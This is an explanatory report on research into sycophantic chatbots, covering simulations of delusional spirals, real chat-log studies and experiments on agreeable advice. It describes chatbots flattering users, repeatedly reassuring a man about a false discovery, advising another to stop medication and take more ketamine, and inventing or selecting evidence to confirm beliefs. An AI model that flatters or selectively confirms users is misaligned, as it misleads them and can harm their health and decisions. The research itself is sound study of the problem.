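The experiment gives limited support to the idea that chatbots should contradict people more. Batista and Griffiths had predicted that more people would find the rule after seeing disconfirming triples than after seeing confirming ones. The rates were 14.1% and 8.4%, but this difference could easily be chance (p = .143). The disconfirming version did better than the default one, but the difference was only narrowly significant (p = .043 on a one-sided test). The disconfirming version clearly made people less sure of their guesses, which has some value when most guesses are wrong, but it is less clear that it helped them find the rule.

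Random triples worked about twice as well as disconfirming ones. Batista and Griffiths report no direct test of that difference, but with roughly 100 people in each group, chance would not usually produce a 15-point gap.

In the random group, 16.1% of people left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. If those who left were the most confused, the random version looks better than it was. It probably still did better than the confirming version, because counting everyone who left as a failure would lower its discovery rate only to about 25%. The 56.8-point fall in confidence is harder to interpret because it comes only from those who stayed.

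The paper's example of a disconfirming triple suggests why triples chosen without regard to the guess worked better than triples chosen to refute it. For someone who guesses "increases by 2", the AI might present 2-8-14. That refutes the guess, but the numbers still go up in equal steps. The participant can move to "even numbers with equal gaps", have that refuted too, and finish on "increasing even numbers", which is wrong. Three different numbers in random order go up only one time in six, so two such triples would both go up only one time in 36. Random triples are therefore likely to rule out several false features at once, including ones the participant has not thought to mention.

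Older work on the puzzle also suggests that the choice of contradicting example matters. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* (Branchini, Bianchi and Burro, 2025) reviews studies in which researchers told people to try cases they expected to fail. The instruction helped in a card game but not in the original number task. In a version where people looked for two complementary rules, about 75% succeeded when given 6-4-2 as an example of the second rule, compared with only about 20% when given 4-4-4. Both triples break Wason's rule, but 6-4-2 draws attention more directly to the direction of the numbers.

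In their own experiment, Branchini and colleagues trained 60 people to list the features of 2-4-6, write down the opposite of each, and build new triples from the opposites. In the trained group, 78% found the rule, compared with 37% of people without training and 38% of people who only listed the features. The trained group tried fewer triples than the untrained one, but more of them were in descending order.

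Contradiction can work very well if it targets the feature that the person has wrong, but somebody has to know or guess which feature that is. An AI that always contradicts will also contradict people who are right. Once a participant has guessed "even numbers", no triple can fit the true rule and violate her guess, so the disconfirming AI could no longer follow its instructions without misleading her. An objection the AI would have made whatever she said has a likelihood ratio of 1, just like automatic praise. The disconfirming triples carried information because they also had to fit the true rule, so participants who trusted the AI on that point could permanently discard their old guess.

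People may not give that trust to a chatbot that disagrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), people discussed political questions with chatbots that either supported or challenged their views. The challenging chatbots made people less certain, but people saw them as highly biased and the supportive ones as unbiased.

The same experiments help to separate the effects of flattery from those of selective evidence. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the third experiment, with 1,183 participants, compared chatbots that supplied facts with chatbots that merely validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the rise in certainty, while validation accounted for people's enjoyment. This fits the number game, where people with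 the enthusiastic chatbot did no worse than people with the ordinary one. A chatbot that stopped complimenting users but still chose facts to suit them would be less pleasant and about as misleading.

Evidence is independent here if the same example would have turned up had the user believed something else. Only the random list meets this condition. It is also a much better source than most people have, because the researchers knew the rule and every triple on the list was a true instance of it. Even so, seven in ten of those who finished did not find the rule, in a five-minute game that offered only two new examples and paid a flat $1.10, with no bonus for being right.

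The manager's order records come close to such a list if she takes all the dates, or a random selection, instead of searching for the ones in September.

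## Long conversations that strengthen a false belief: a simulation and real chat records

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto, talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days in May 2025. He began by asking it to explain pi and came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. According to *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a New York Times report syndicated in DT Next, he asked the chatbot for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time. He gave up the belief after describing his discovery to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which estimated that the chance it was true was close to zero. He is now suing OpenAI (Milton, 2026, *Man vs. Machine*).

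Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant, used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before he began discussing with it the idea that the world is a computer simulation, according to The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025). An excerpt in Longreads (2025) describes what followed. Torres came to believe that he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he stopped taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication and took more ketamine. He cut ties with friends and family. Torres had no known history of mental illness.

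The chatbot's contribution is hard to judge in either case, because nobody knows what each man would have believed after the same number of hours with a chatbot that disagreed with him. Gruber (2025) objected that the report on Torres gave plenty of evidence that ChatGPT had fed his delusions but none that it had caused them. A psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of Brooks's chat saw signs of a manic episode and thought his cannabis use was significant, but Brooks's own therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

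### An echo chamber with one person in it

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe such conversations as a feedback loop. A person states a belief, and the chatbot validates it. The person becomes more convinced and says so, and the chatbot bases its next answer partly on that message. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people reinforce a delusion they share. In an ordinary echo chamber, the other people have their own sources, whereas the chatbot gets much of its material from the person it is answering.

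Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a worker with some degree of paranoia. Another played the chatbot, with instructions that ranged from reinforcing the paranoia to asking questions about it. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This is fairly weak evidence about people, because both speakers were language models playing roles.

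### A model of the loop

Kartik Chandra and colleagues, in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether the loop needs a vulnerable or careless person at all. Their simulated user follows Bayes' rule perfectly. She is trying to decide whether a vaccine is safe or dangerous, and starts at even odds. In fact it is safe. Each round of conversation has four steps:

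1. The user states one of the two views, chosen at random in proportion to her belief. If she is 60% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, she says so 60% of the time.
2. The bot sees two new pieces of evidence. Each points towards safety with probability 3/5. If the vaccine were dangerous, that probability would be 2/5.
3. The bot reports one piece of evidence. With probability $\pi$, the sycophancy rate, it reports whatever will most strengthen the view she has just stated, and invents evidence if it has to. Otherwise it picks one of its two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
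4. The user updates her belief as if the bot were always impartial.

A conversation counts as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if she is at least 99% confident in the false view at any point. This bot is more biased than the one in Batista and Griffiths' model.

Each report of danger multiplies the user's odds of danger by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5), and each report of safety divides them by 1.5. Confidence of 99% means odds of 99:1. Since $1.5^{11}$ is about 86 and $1.5^{12}$ is about 130, she needs 12 more reports of danger than of safety to reach that confidence.

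Suppose the bot flatters her in every round and she begins by calling the vaccine dangerous. The bot confirms this, and her confidence that it is dangerous rises to 60%. If she keeps repeating the claim, her confidence rises to 69%, then 77%, and passes 99% after 12 confirmations. At 60%, she still has a 40% chance of calling the vaccine safe in the next round, in which case the bot confirms that instead and returns her to even odds. Such reversals become rarer as she grows more confident. Across all the paths she could take, a user who opens with the false view has about a 74% chance of ending up certain of it. Once she has heard three more reports of danger than of safety, the chance is 97%.

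Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times. If he had given each reassurance the weight of one report in this model, the first 12 would have been enough to convince him, although automatic reassurance deserves almost no weight.

### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each sycophancy rate from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. With an impartial bot, catastrophic spirals were very rare, though an unlucky run of evidence occasionally produced one. At a sycophancy rate of 0.1, they were significantly more common. At a rate of 1, they occurred in half of all conversations. The bot's reports carried no information about the vaccine at that rate, so users were as likely to settle on one view as on the other.

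They also ran a bot that made things up at random, without regard to what the user had said. It caused some spirals too, but fewer than the sycophantic bot at every rate above zero. The model is simple enough to calculate the approximate size of these effects from its settings:

| What the bot does | Trusting users who reach 99% confidence in the false view |
|---|---|
| Always reports impartially | 0.7% |
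| Flatters in one round in ten, otherwise reports impartially | 2% to 3% |
| Always flatters, but only with true evidence | 15% |
| Always reports at random | 23% |
| Always flatters, and invents evidence if necessary | 50% |

The bots in the last two rows are equally uninformative about the vaccine. The random bot's errors tend to cancel out, so most of its users never see 12 more reports pointing the wrong way than the right way within 100 rounds. The flattering bot's errors accumulate because each one makes the user more likely to prompt another of the same kind.

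According to PPC Land, the paper uses sycophancy rates of 50% to 70%, which other researchers measured in leading models in 2025, as a rough guide to real systems. In the simulation, a 60% rate leads about 36% of trusting users into a catastrophic spiral. This figure does not predict what happens with real chatbots, because a real chatbot's sycophantic answer is not necessarily the most confirming one it could have given.

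### A bot that can only tell the truth

As a first remedy, Chandra and colleagues stopped the bot from inventing evidence, but it could still choose which of its two true pieces to report. Spirals became much less common, but they still increased with the sycophancy rate and were significantly more common than in the impartial baseline even at a rate of 0.1.

When the user calls the vaccine dangerous, an impartial bot reports evidence of danger 40% of the time. A truthful flatterer can do so whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence points that way, which happens 64% of the time. A user at even odds still hears about danger in 40% of rounds overall, the same as from an impartial bot, because she calls the vaccine safe half the time and the flatterer can then report evidence of safety even more often. As she leans towards danger, she hears about it more often. Once she is more than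 about 71% sure the vaccine is dangerous, most of the reports she receives support that belief, and she tends to become surer still.

A later mathematical model, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), produces a similar result. Flattery beyond a critical threshold creates two stable opinions, one of them delusional.

The truthful bot looks fairly harmless here partly because it has only two pieces of evidence to choose from in each round. With ten, it could find a true piece in favour of danger 99.4% of the time, and would be nearly as misleading as a bot that lies. Real chatbots have far more than ten facts to draw on for most questions, so making them cite genuine sources would help less than the simulation suggests, unless something also controls which sources they pick.

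### A user who knows about flattery

The other remedy was to warn the user that the bot may be sycophantic. This informed user does not know how often the bot is sycophantic, and starts out treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. As the conversation goes on, she revises her beliefs about the vaccine and the bot together.

Suppose for simplicity that she has settled on a flattery rate of one half. When she calls the vaccine dangerous, the bot agrees with probability 0.8 if it is dangerous (0.5 from flattery and 0.3 from honest reporting) and 0.7 if it is safe, so the likelihood ratio for agreement is only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. If the bot contradicts her, it must be reporting honestly, so she gives the contradiction the full weight of 1.5. One contradiction therefore cancels about three confirmations, and she needs 35 net confirmations to pass 99% confidence, compared with 12 for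 the trusting user.

Warnings reduced spirals at every sycophancy rate. The informed user's spiral rate stayed significantly above the impartial baseline when the bot flattered in 10% to 50% of rounds, but declined from 60% upwards because nearly constant agreement made the flattery easy to detect. Bots that flattered only some of the time were dangerous because they were informative enough to give her reason to keep listening.

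Combining the remedies did not eliminate the problem either. At sycophancy rates of 0.2 and above, spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot. Informed users also did worse with a sycophantic bot that told the truth than with one that invented evidence. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selected facts leave fewer statistical traces than invented evidence does.

These remaining effects are small, however, so in the model a warning removes nearly all of the harm. PPC Land notes that the chart for informed users runs only up to 1.5%, while the chart for trusting users runs up to 60%. Some errors are also unavoidable, since even an ideal reasoner who starts at even odds and has a correct picture of her source can become 99% confident in a falsehood about 1% of the time.

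A warning is much less certain to do this for real people. The simulated user knows exactly how a flattering bot chooses its reports and discounts them correctly in every round. Brooks had a small-print notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Torres realised that the chatbot was flattering him, but he was still taken in, according to The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove*. People sometimes discount flattery in experiments, but those experiments are far shorter than three weeks.

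### What the chat records contain

The best evidence on real conversations of this kind comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which collected and analysed the chat logs of 19 people. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some participants answered a survey about chatbot harm, and others came through journalists or the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who feel that AI has harmed them. About 81% of the messages whose model could be identified came from chats with GPT-4o.

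The researchers drew up 28 codes for things that a user or chatbot might do in a message, such as expressing isolation or claiming to be sentient. They then had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, apply the codes to every message. Averaged across participants, the results included:

- Users expressed delusional beliefs in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots endorsed such beliefs in 29.4% of theirs.
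- Chatbots affirmed or encouraged the user in 65% of their messages.
- Chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%.
- Chatbots dismissed counterevidence in only 2.7% of their messages.

Conversations continued more than twice as long after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages at the same stage. When users disclosed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56.4% of cases, though this figure is based on just 69 messages.

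Some of the codes are much more reliable than others. Moore and colleagues checked a sample of 560 messages by hand, and the language model's labels matched the majority of human raters on 77.9% of them. Humans confirmed 15 of the 18 sampled messages labeled as affirming the user, but only 4 of the 13 labeled as attributing grand significance. The 65% figure for affirming the user is therefore fairly believable, and the 37.5% figure for grand significance is probably much too high. The paper reports the overall rate of sycophancy as more than 80% of chatbot messages in one place and more than 70% in another. Both figures include messages that merely restate what the user has said, which many people would not call flattery.

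The frequent affirmation fits the model, but the sample cannot show that affirmation caused the delusions. Everyone in the sample believed that a chatbot had harmed them, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion. They had no comparison group of people who used the same chatbots heavily and came to no harm, and GPT-4o may have affirmed those people just as often. A sample of 19 volunteers also cannot show how common such spirals are, and the researchers had no official diagnoses to show who was already unwell.

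The chatbots have changed since most of these conversations took place. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes SpiralBench, a test that runs 20-turn conversations between a chatbot and a simulated user. In that test, GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than GPT-4o and pushed back more. Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy and delusional content in their GPT-5 logs, but they had too few of those logs to compare the two models.

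### Who influences whom

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 people recruited in the same way to look for the feedback loop. They labelled each message by whether it endorsed a delusion, then fitted a statistical model in which each endorsement makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. In the model, the user and the chatbot each influence their own later messages and the other's. The model fitted the logs far better than a version without the chatbot's influence on the user.

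Users had a strong effect on the chatbot, but this effect halved within about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on users was weaker but lasted nearly twice as long. The chatbot's earlier messages had the largest accumulated effect, on average roughly tripling the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. Each of the other three paths of influence raised the odds by 27% to 48%.

Chandra and colleagues' simulated bot responds only to what the user has just said, so if she changes her mind, its responses change too. A real chatbot also continues from its own earlier text. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed Brooks's transcript for the New York Times, compared chatbots to improvising actors who build on the scene so far. If that is right, making a chatbot less likely to agree would solve only part of the problem, and developers should also test whether it can retract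 something it has already endorsed.

The statistical pattern could also arise because conversations tend to stay on one subject. A long exchange about a user's supernatural powers would produce a run of "yes" messages even if neither party influenced the other. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their method shows which messages tend to precede which, and that hidden common causes could account for the pattern. An experiment could settle the question, but it would mean trying to induce delusions in people, which they ruled out as unethical.

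### A user with nobody else to ask

The model's most important assumption is that the user learns about the vaccine only from the bot. It also reduces belief to a choice between two claims and starts her at even odds, whereas most people start out fairly sure that they have not made a revolutionary discovery in mathematics. A sceptical start would make spirals rarer, and so would outside information, though perhaps by less than one might hope. Suppose that a trusting user who is nearly certain of the false view hears one report per round from a bot that always flatters her and one from an honest source. The honest reports point towards the truth three times in five, so on average they offset only a fifth of the bot's influence. She would need five honest reports per round to stop drifting, on average, towards the false view.

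Brooks wrote to security professionals and government agencies for outside opinions, but hardly anyone replied. ChatGPT told him that they were silent because his findings were so serious. In the simulation, a chatbot can only add evidence of its own, but ChatGPT also changed how Brooks interpreted evidence from elsewhere.

Gemini's answer persuaded Brooks when the silence had not, but the New York Times found that the brand of chatbot did not explain the difference. Its reporters gave parts of his ChatGPT conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and asked each to continue. Both affirmed his supposed breakthroughs much as ChatGPT had, regardless of where in the conversation they started. When Brooks himself consulted Gemini, he had described the whole theory in a new chat that contained no earlier praise. Starting a new conversation may therefore matter more than switching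 to another company's chatbot when someone wants a second opinion.

Another man, James, still believed that he had to rescue his chatbot when he came across a newspaper article about Brooks. He told Michigan Public (2026) that he recognised his own story within a few paragraphs. Neither he nor ChatGPT had influenced what the article said. But both men gave up their false beliefs, which is partly why their stories are known, and nobody has counted the people who read something similar and kept believing.

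## Agreeable advice and actual decisions: two experiments with different results

People who ask a chatbot about a quarrel with a flatmate, or about splitting $1,000 between savings and shares, usually spend a few minutes on it before acting, far less than the three weeks Brooks spent. Two research groups published large experiments on such short conversations in 2026. One found that agreeable AI left people surer they had been right and less willing to apologise. The other found that agreeable AI brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together and made some of those decisions more accurate. Much of the apparent contradiction arises because the groups made different comparisons.

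### How often AI models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. They used three collections of text:

- 3,027 open requests for advice, each paired with a human reply. Human repliers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 points higher.
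- 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged that all of these posters were. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.
- 6,560 statements describing possibly harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed 47% of these, with no human figure for comparison.

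According to the paper's summary, AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This is a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. On the advice requests, humans endorsed the user 39% of the time. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from that rate, and The Decoder gives the differences as 38 to 55 percentage points. The average model therefore endorsed the user about 87% of the time, more than twice the human rate. If models had endorsed users 1.48 times as often as humans did, their rate would have been only 58%. For the Reddit posts a ratio is impossible, because the human rate was zero by definition. The 49% seems to be an average across the collections. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported that models affirmed people "48 percent more than humans did" on the advice requests, which many readers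 will have taken for a much smaller gap than the real one.

Both comparisons with people also depend on which answers or posts the researchers included. The 87% covers only answers that took an explicit side, which for a typical model meant 885 of the 3,027 requests. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, report that models still endorsed users far more than people did when the remaining answers were counted in other ways. The human rate of zero on the Reddit posts comes from choosing only posts where the verdict went against the poster. A new panel of readers would probably have excused some of those posters, although the researchers say their result holds when checked against the judgements of paid online raters.

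### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined that they had written one of four Reddit posts. The researchers had chosen posts in which GPT-4o excused a writer whom other users condemned. Each participant read either GPT-4o's supportive reply or a rewritten version telling them they were in the wrong. Participants then wrote a message to the other person in the story, and afterwards rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

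In the third experiment, people discussed a real conflict from their past with GPT-4o for eight rounds. To take part, they had to remember a conflict very similar to one of four ambiguous situations, such as excluding someone. The model had hidden instructions to treat whatever the user had done either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The supportive version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

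The table gives the difference that the supportive AI made, compared with the critical one, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chat, the average rating for feeling in the right was about 4.2 with the critical AI and 5.2 with the supportive one. In the written messages, three quarters of the people who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had read supportive ones.

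Neither a warm, human tone nor telling people that the reply came from an AI significantly changed how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. People did trust the same reply less when they thought an AI had written it.

#### The person missing from the conversation

Cheng and colleagues also searched the AI's replies for a possible cause. Supportive replies were less likely than critical ones to mention the other person in the conflict or to consider that person's point of view. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers did not vary mentions of the other person separately from support, so it cannot show that the omission made people less willing to apologise. It does suggest that a supportive conversation can easily leave the other person's point of view unexamined.

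Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister ruined her birthday dinner by arriving two hours late, and asks whether she should demand an apology. The chatbot has only her account, which assumes that she gave her sister the right time. If she didn't, she is the one who should apologise. Asking what the sister would say about the evening might expose that assumption. If the chatbot instead replies about the woman's right to feel hurt, the assumption stays hidden, and they can agree on what to do without either of them having questioned her story.

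Like the supportive AI, the critical AI in the live chat did not test people's stories. Both AIs' instructions set the verdict before the user typed anything, so neither verdict was evidence about the conflict. Participants did not know this, and the two groups ended up one point apart. The experiment also doesn't show which group saw itself more accurately, because nobody established who was right in the 800 real conflicts.

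The experiments also didn't include a neutral AI or a group that got no advice. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much of the one-point gap came from support making people surer of themselves and how much came from criticism making them less sure.

### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann did include people who decided without AI. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 Americans and gave each ten of 30 decision tasks. The tasks came from an earlier economics study, so the researchers couldn't pick ones that suited a particular result. Participants invested money, forecast a company's earnings, shared $3 with a stranger or chose how many dull counting jobs to do. Most tasks could affect somebody's real pay.

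Each task began with a description and two comprehension questions. Participants then said which way they were leaning and were randomly assigned to no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with a more sycophantic one. Everyone experienced all three conditions during the study. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The participant's opening message, which they could edit, described the task and stated their leaning. After chatting for two and a half to four minutes, participants made their decision.

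One task shows how the same advice can move two people in opposite directions. A red bag holds 60% red marbles and a blue bag holds 40%. Someone picks a bag, with the blue bag twice as likely to be chosen, and draws a red marble from it. Participants estimate the probability that it is the red bag. The odds that it is the red bag start at 1:2, and drawing a red marble multiplies them by 1.5, which gives 3:4, or about 43%. A participant who forgets that the blue bag was more likely to be chosen will say 60%, and one who ignores the marble will say 33%. A chatbot that explained the calculation would lower the first answer and raise the second.

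#### Measuring the flattery

To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations relevant to the tasks, such as the boredom of the counting jobs or the pay for doing more of them. They then used a language model to mark which considerations the chatbot had raised in more than 10,000 conversations. The model's labels matched human assistants' labels 79% of the time, while the assistants matched one another 73% of the time.

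The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given consideration when the consideration supported the user's leaning than when the user leaned the other way. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. The more sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons, and 77% of the considerations it raised were supportive.

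#### What happened to the decisions

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people who leaned towards a higher answer and those who leaned towards a lower one. The gap would have widened if this flattery had pushed people further the way they already leaned. Without a chat, the higher group ended up 1.03 standard deviations above the lower group. The chatbot brought the higher group down by 0.11 and the lower group up by 0.10, which reduced the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth.

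The estimates showed narrowing in 25 of the 30 tasks, but the effect was at least marginally significant in only ten of those. Only one task, pricing two bags of coffee, showed a marginally significant effect in the other direction, which could easily be chance among 30 tasks.

Part of the 0.22 convergence may be an artefact. In three of the tasks, people chose between two options, so a participant already at one end of the scale could only move towards the other. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with participants' ratings of their certainty, the convergence fell to 0.13.

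The more sycophantic chatbot removed almost all of the benefit. The gap was only 0.03 smaller than without a chat, which is indistinguishable from no change. Extra flattery therefore left people further apart than the less sycophantic chatbot did, but no further apart than people who received no advice.

Before seeing the results, 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields predicted what the ordinary chatbot would do. Most (84.7%) correctly expected it to be sycophantic, but 82.3% wrongly thought that a sycophantic chatbot would make decisions diverge. Most of the few who predicted convergence expected flattery to backfire, with more of it producing more convergence, which was also wrong. The survey asked about sycophancy immediately before asking about its effect, which may have made the predictions more pessimistic.

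#### Convergence and accuracy

People's decisions can converge without anyone testing the advice behind them. For example, they would match perfectly if everyone copied the same wrong answer from a chatbot. Convergence shows that the AI's tendency to adapt to each person did not dominate its advice, but not that the advice was good.

On the seven tasks that had a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The gain is modest, but it is hard to explain if people were merely repeating flattery or answering at random. Nobody can say whether decisions improved on the other 23 tasks, such as how much to give a stranger, because they had no correct answer.

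On the tasks without a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also raised people's confidence in their choices by 0.13 standard deviations, and the more sycophantic one raised it by 0.20. But there was no sign that the extra sycophancy improved people's choices on the tasks that could be scored.

### How people might see through flattery

These results need explaining, because nearly two thirds of the considerations people heard supported what they already thought. Someone who simply counted the points on each side should have moved further toward the side they already favored. Conlon and Schwardmann found no evidence that people gave opposing points more weight than supporting ones.

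They propose that people expect flattery and subtract it. Suppose two managers at the software firm are forecasting how many schools will buy. One starts at 120 and the other at 100. The chatbot estimates 112 but shifts its answer by 4 toward each manager's forecast, telling the first 116 and the second 108. If both managers know about the shift, each can recover the 112. If they then give that estimate the same weight as their own, they finish at 116 and 106, which halves their disagreement.

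In general, if the managers start a distance $G$ apart and give the chatbot's estimate a weight of $w$, the gap between them changes by

$$w\,\bigl[\,2(\beta - \hat\beta) - G\,\bigr]$$

where $\beta$ is the amount of flattery and $\hat\beta$ is the amount they expect. Only the unexpected part, $\beta - \hat\beta$, pushes them apart.

| Flattery | Flattery expected | Final forecasts | Gap (20 at the start) |
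|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 116 and 106 | 10 |
| 7 | 4 | 117.5 and 104.5 | 13 |
| 4 | 0 | 118 and 104 | 14 |
| 12 | 0 | 122 and 100 | 22 |

A manager who expects no flattery still learns something from a mildly flattering chatbot. Her disagreement with her colleague grows only if the unexpected flattery is more than half the size of their initial disagreement. In the full model, people who are unsure how much the chatbot flatters give its estimate less weight, so they learn less from it when its flattery is unpredictable, even if they correct for the flattery properly on average.

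This result is far more reassuring than that of *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, where some simulated users who know about the flattery still become certain of something false. In that simulation, flattery replaces the bot's evidence instead of shifting it by a predictable amount, so users cannot correct for it by subtracting that amount. The two models also measure different outcomes, and advice that is harmless on average can still lead a few people badly astray. An experiment that measures average decisions after a three-minute chat would hardly show these cases.

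#### Do people really subtract it?

Conlon and Schwardmann did not observe anyone correcting for flattery. Their best evidence that people do is that the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.29 standard deviations among people who used AI tools at least weekly, compared with 0.07 among those who used them less. Frequent users may have learned how much to discount for flattery. But they also found the chats considerably more useful, so they may just have given the AI's advice more weight, which would produce more convergence in the same formula even if they understood flattery no better.

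Dan Jurafsky, who worked on Cheng and colleagues' experiments, said that flattery affects people even when they recognise it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In their preprint, Cheng and colleagues note that people described the supportive AI as "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one, and someone who considers a source objective has no reason to correct for its bias.

Convergence might also have a simpler cause, one that doesn't require participants to notice that the chatbot is being agreeable. A chatbot can agree with the direction of someone's leaning while suggesting a moderate amount. In one published conversation, a participant dividing $1,000 between savings and a stock fund was leaning towards savings. The chatbot agreed and proposed an 80/20 split, and the participant put $200 into the fund. If the participant had planned to invest nothing, an agreeable conversation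 would have made the decision less extreme. This remains a guess, because nobody recorded what amount the participant had in mind beforehand.

#### Time and questions

Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that the chatbot helped merely by making people stop and think. If it had, longer chats and chats in which the AI asked more questions should have produced more convergence. The estimated effect of an extra minute was zero, and that of an extra question was close to zero.

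The content of the conversation mattered more. Decisions converged more when the chatbot raised a larger share of opposing considerations and stated more checkable facts. On the tasks with a correct answer, they also converged more when the chatbot mentioned a number close to that answer. These are correlations, since the researchers did not assign facts or opposing points at random.

This result suggests that slowing people down may not be enough, but it is not strong evidence against doing so. All the chats lasted between two and a half and four minutes, a range too narrow to show much about what more time would do. Within the margin of error, an extra minute could have narrowed or widened the gap by about 0.12 standard deviations, more than half of the main effect. The researchers counted questions by counting question marks, so "does that feel worth it for you?" counted as much as a question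 that exposed a false assumption. Everyone, including people who got no chat, had already paused to state a leaning, so the experiment cannot show what effect that pause had.

### Why the two studies disagree

The biggest difference between the experiments is the comparison group. Cheng and colleagues compared an AI that always approved with one that always disapproved, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary AI with no AI. A chatbot could easily leave people less willing to apologise than a disapproving one would, but still leave them no worse than if they had not consulted a chatbot.

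The two experiments' findings agree where their designs overlap. Conlon and Schwardmann's two chatbots differed only in how sycophantic they were, and the more sycophantic one left opposite-leaning people 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the ordinary one. Cheng and colleagues' one-point gap in the live chat is roughly 0.6 standard deviations, judging from its published margin of error. The outcomes are too different to compare exactly, but one would expect a contrast between approval and condemnation to have a larger effect than one between ordinary and extra flattery.

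Research on political opinions suggests that the comparison group matters even when the subject is personal. In the first experiment by Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 1,083 people took part and the issue was gun control, while a control group chatted with the AI about owning dogs and cats, according to PsyPost. Conlon and Schwardmann summarise the results as showing that standard models had no effect on attitudes, so an ordinary chatbot changed views about as little as the conversation about pets did. By their summary, chatbots told to be sycophantic or challenging sometimes did shift attitudes.

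The subject matter probably accounts for some of the remaining difference. In the economic tasks, everyone read the same complete description, and a chatbot could add arithmetic or general knowledge that either side would find useful. In a quarrel, the chatbot has only the user's version of events, so it lacks the facts to correct a false account, although it can ask about the other person. People also have more reason to accept praise for their past behaviour than for their choice of a savings rate.

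This explanation may still hold even though Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between tasks that involved moral or social concerns and those that did not. In their moral tasks, people divided small sums with anonymous strangers or judged a hypothetical policy, and nobody had to decide whether they had treated a friend badly. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery may do more harm on subjects closer to people's identity, and they cite Cheng and colleagues' findings as a sign of this.

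The studies also measured different kinds of outcome. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, people discussed real relationships and then rated whether they should apologise, but nobody checked whether they did. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded decisions that mostly had real consequences, though these were usually worth only a few dollars. Intentions are easier to change than behaviour, so someone who leaves a flattering chat feeling entirely in the right may still apologise on seeing that their friend is miserable.

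No experiment has yet compared people in a real quarrel who used an ordinary chatbot with people who used none, and then followed up to see what they did. The evidence so far supports only a fairly narrow conclusion, that when the AI has useful information to give, ordinary sycophancy does not usually outweigh it. Sycophancy is more worrying when the user supplies all the facts.

### Whether people want agreement

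Cheng and colleagues found that people prefer flattering AI. Compared with people who got the critical AI, those who got the supportive one rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted it more. In the live chat, they were also 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. The researchers conclude that developers have little incentive to make their models less sycophantic.

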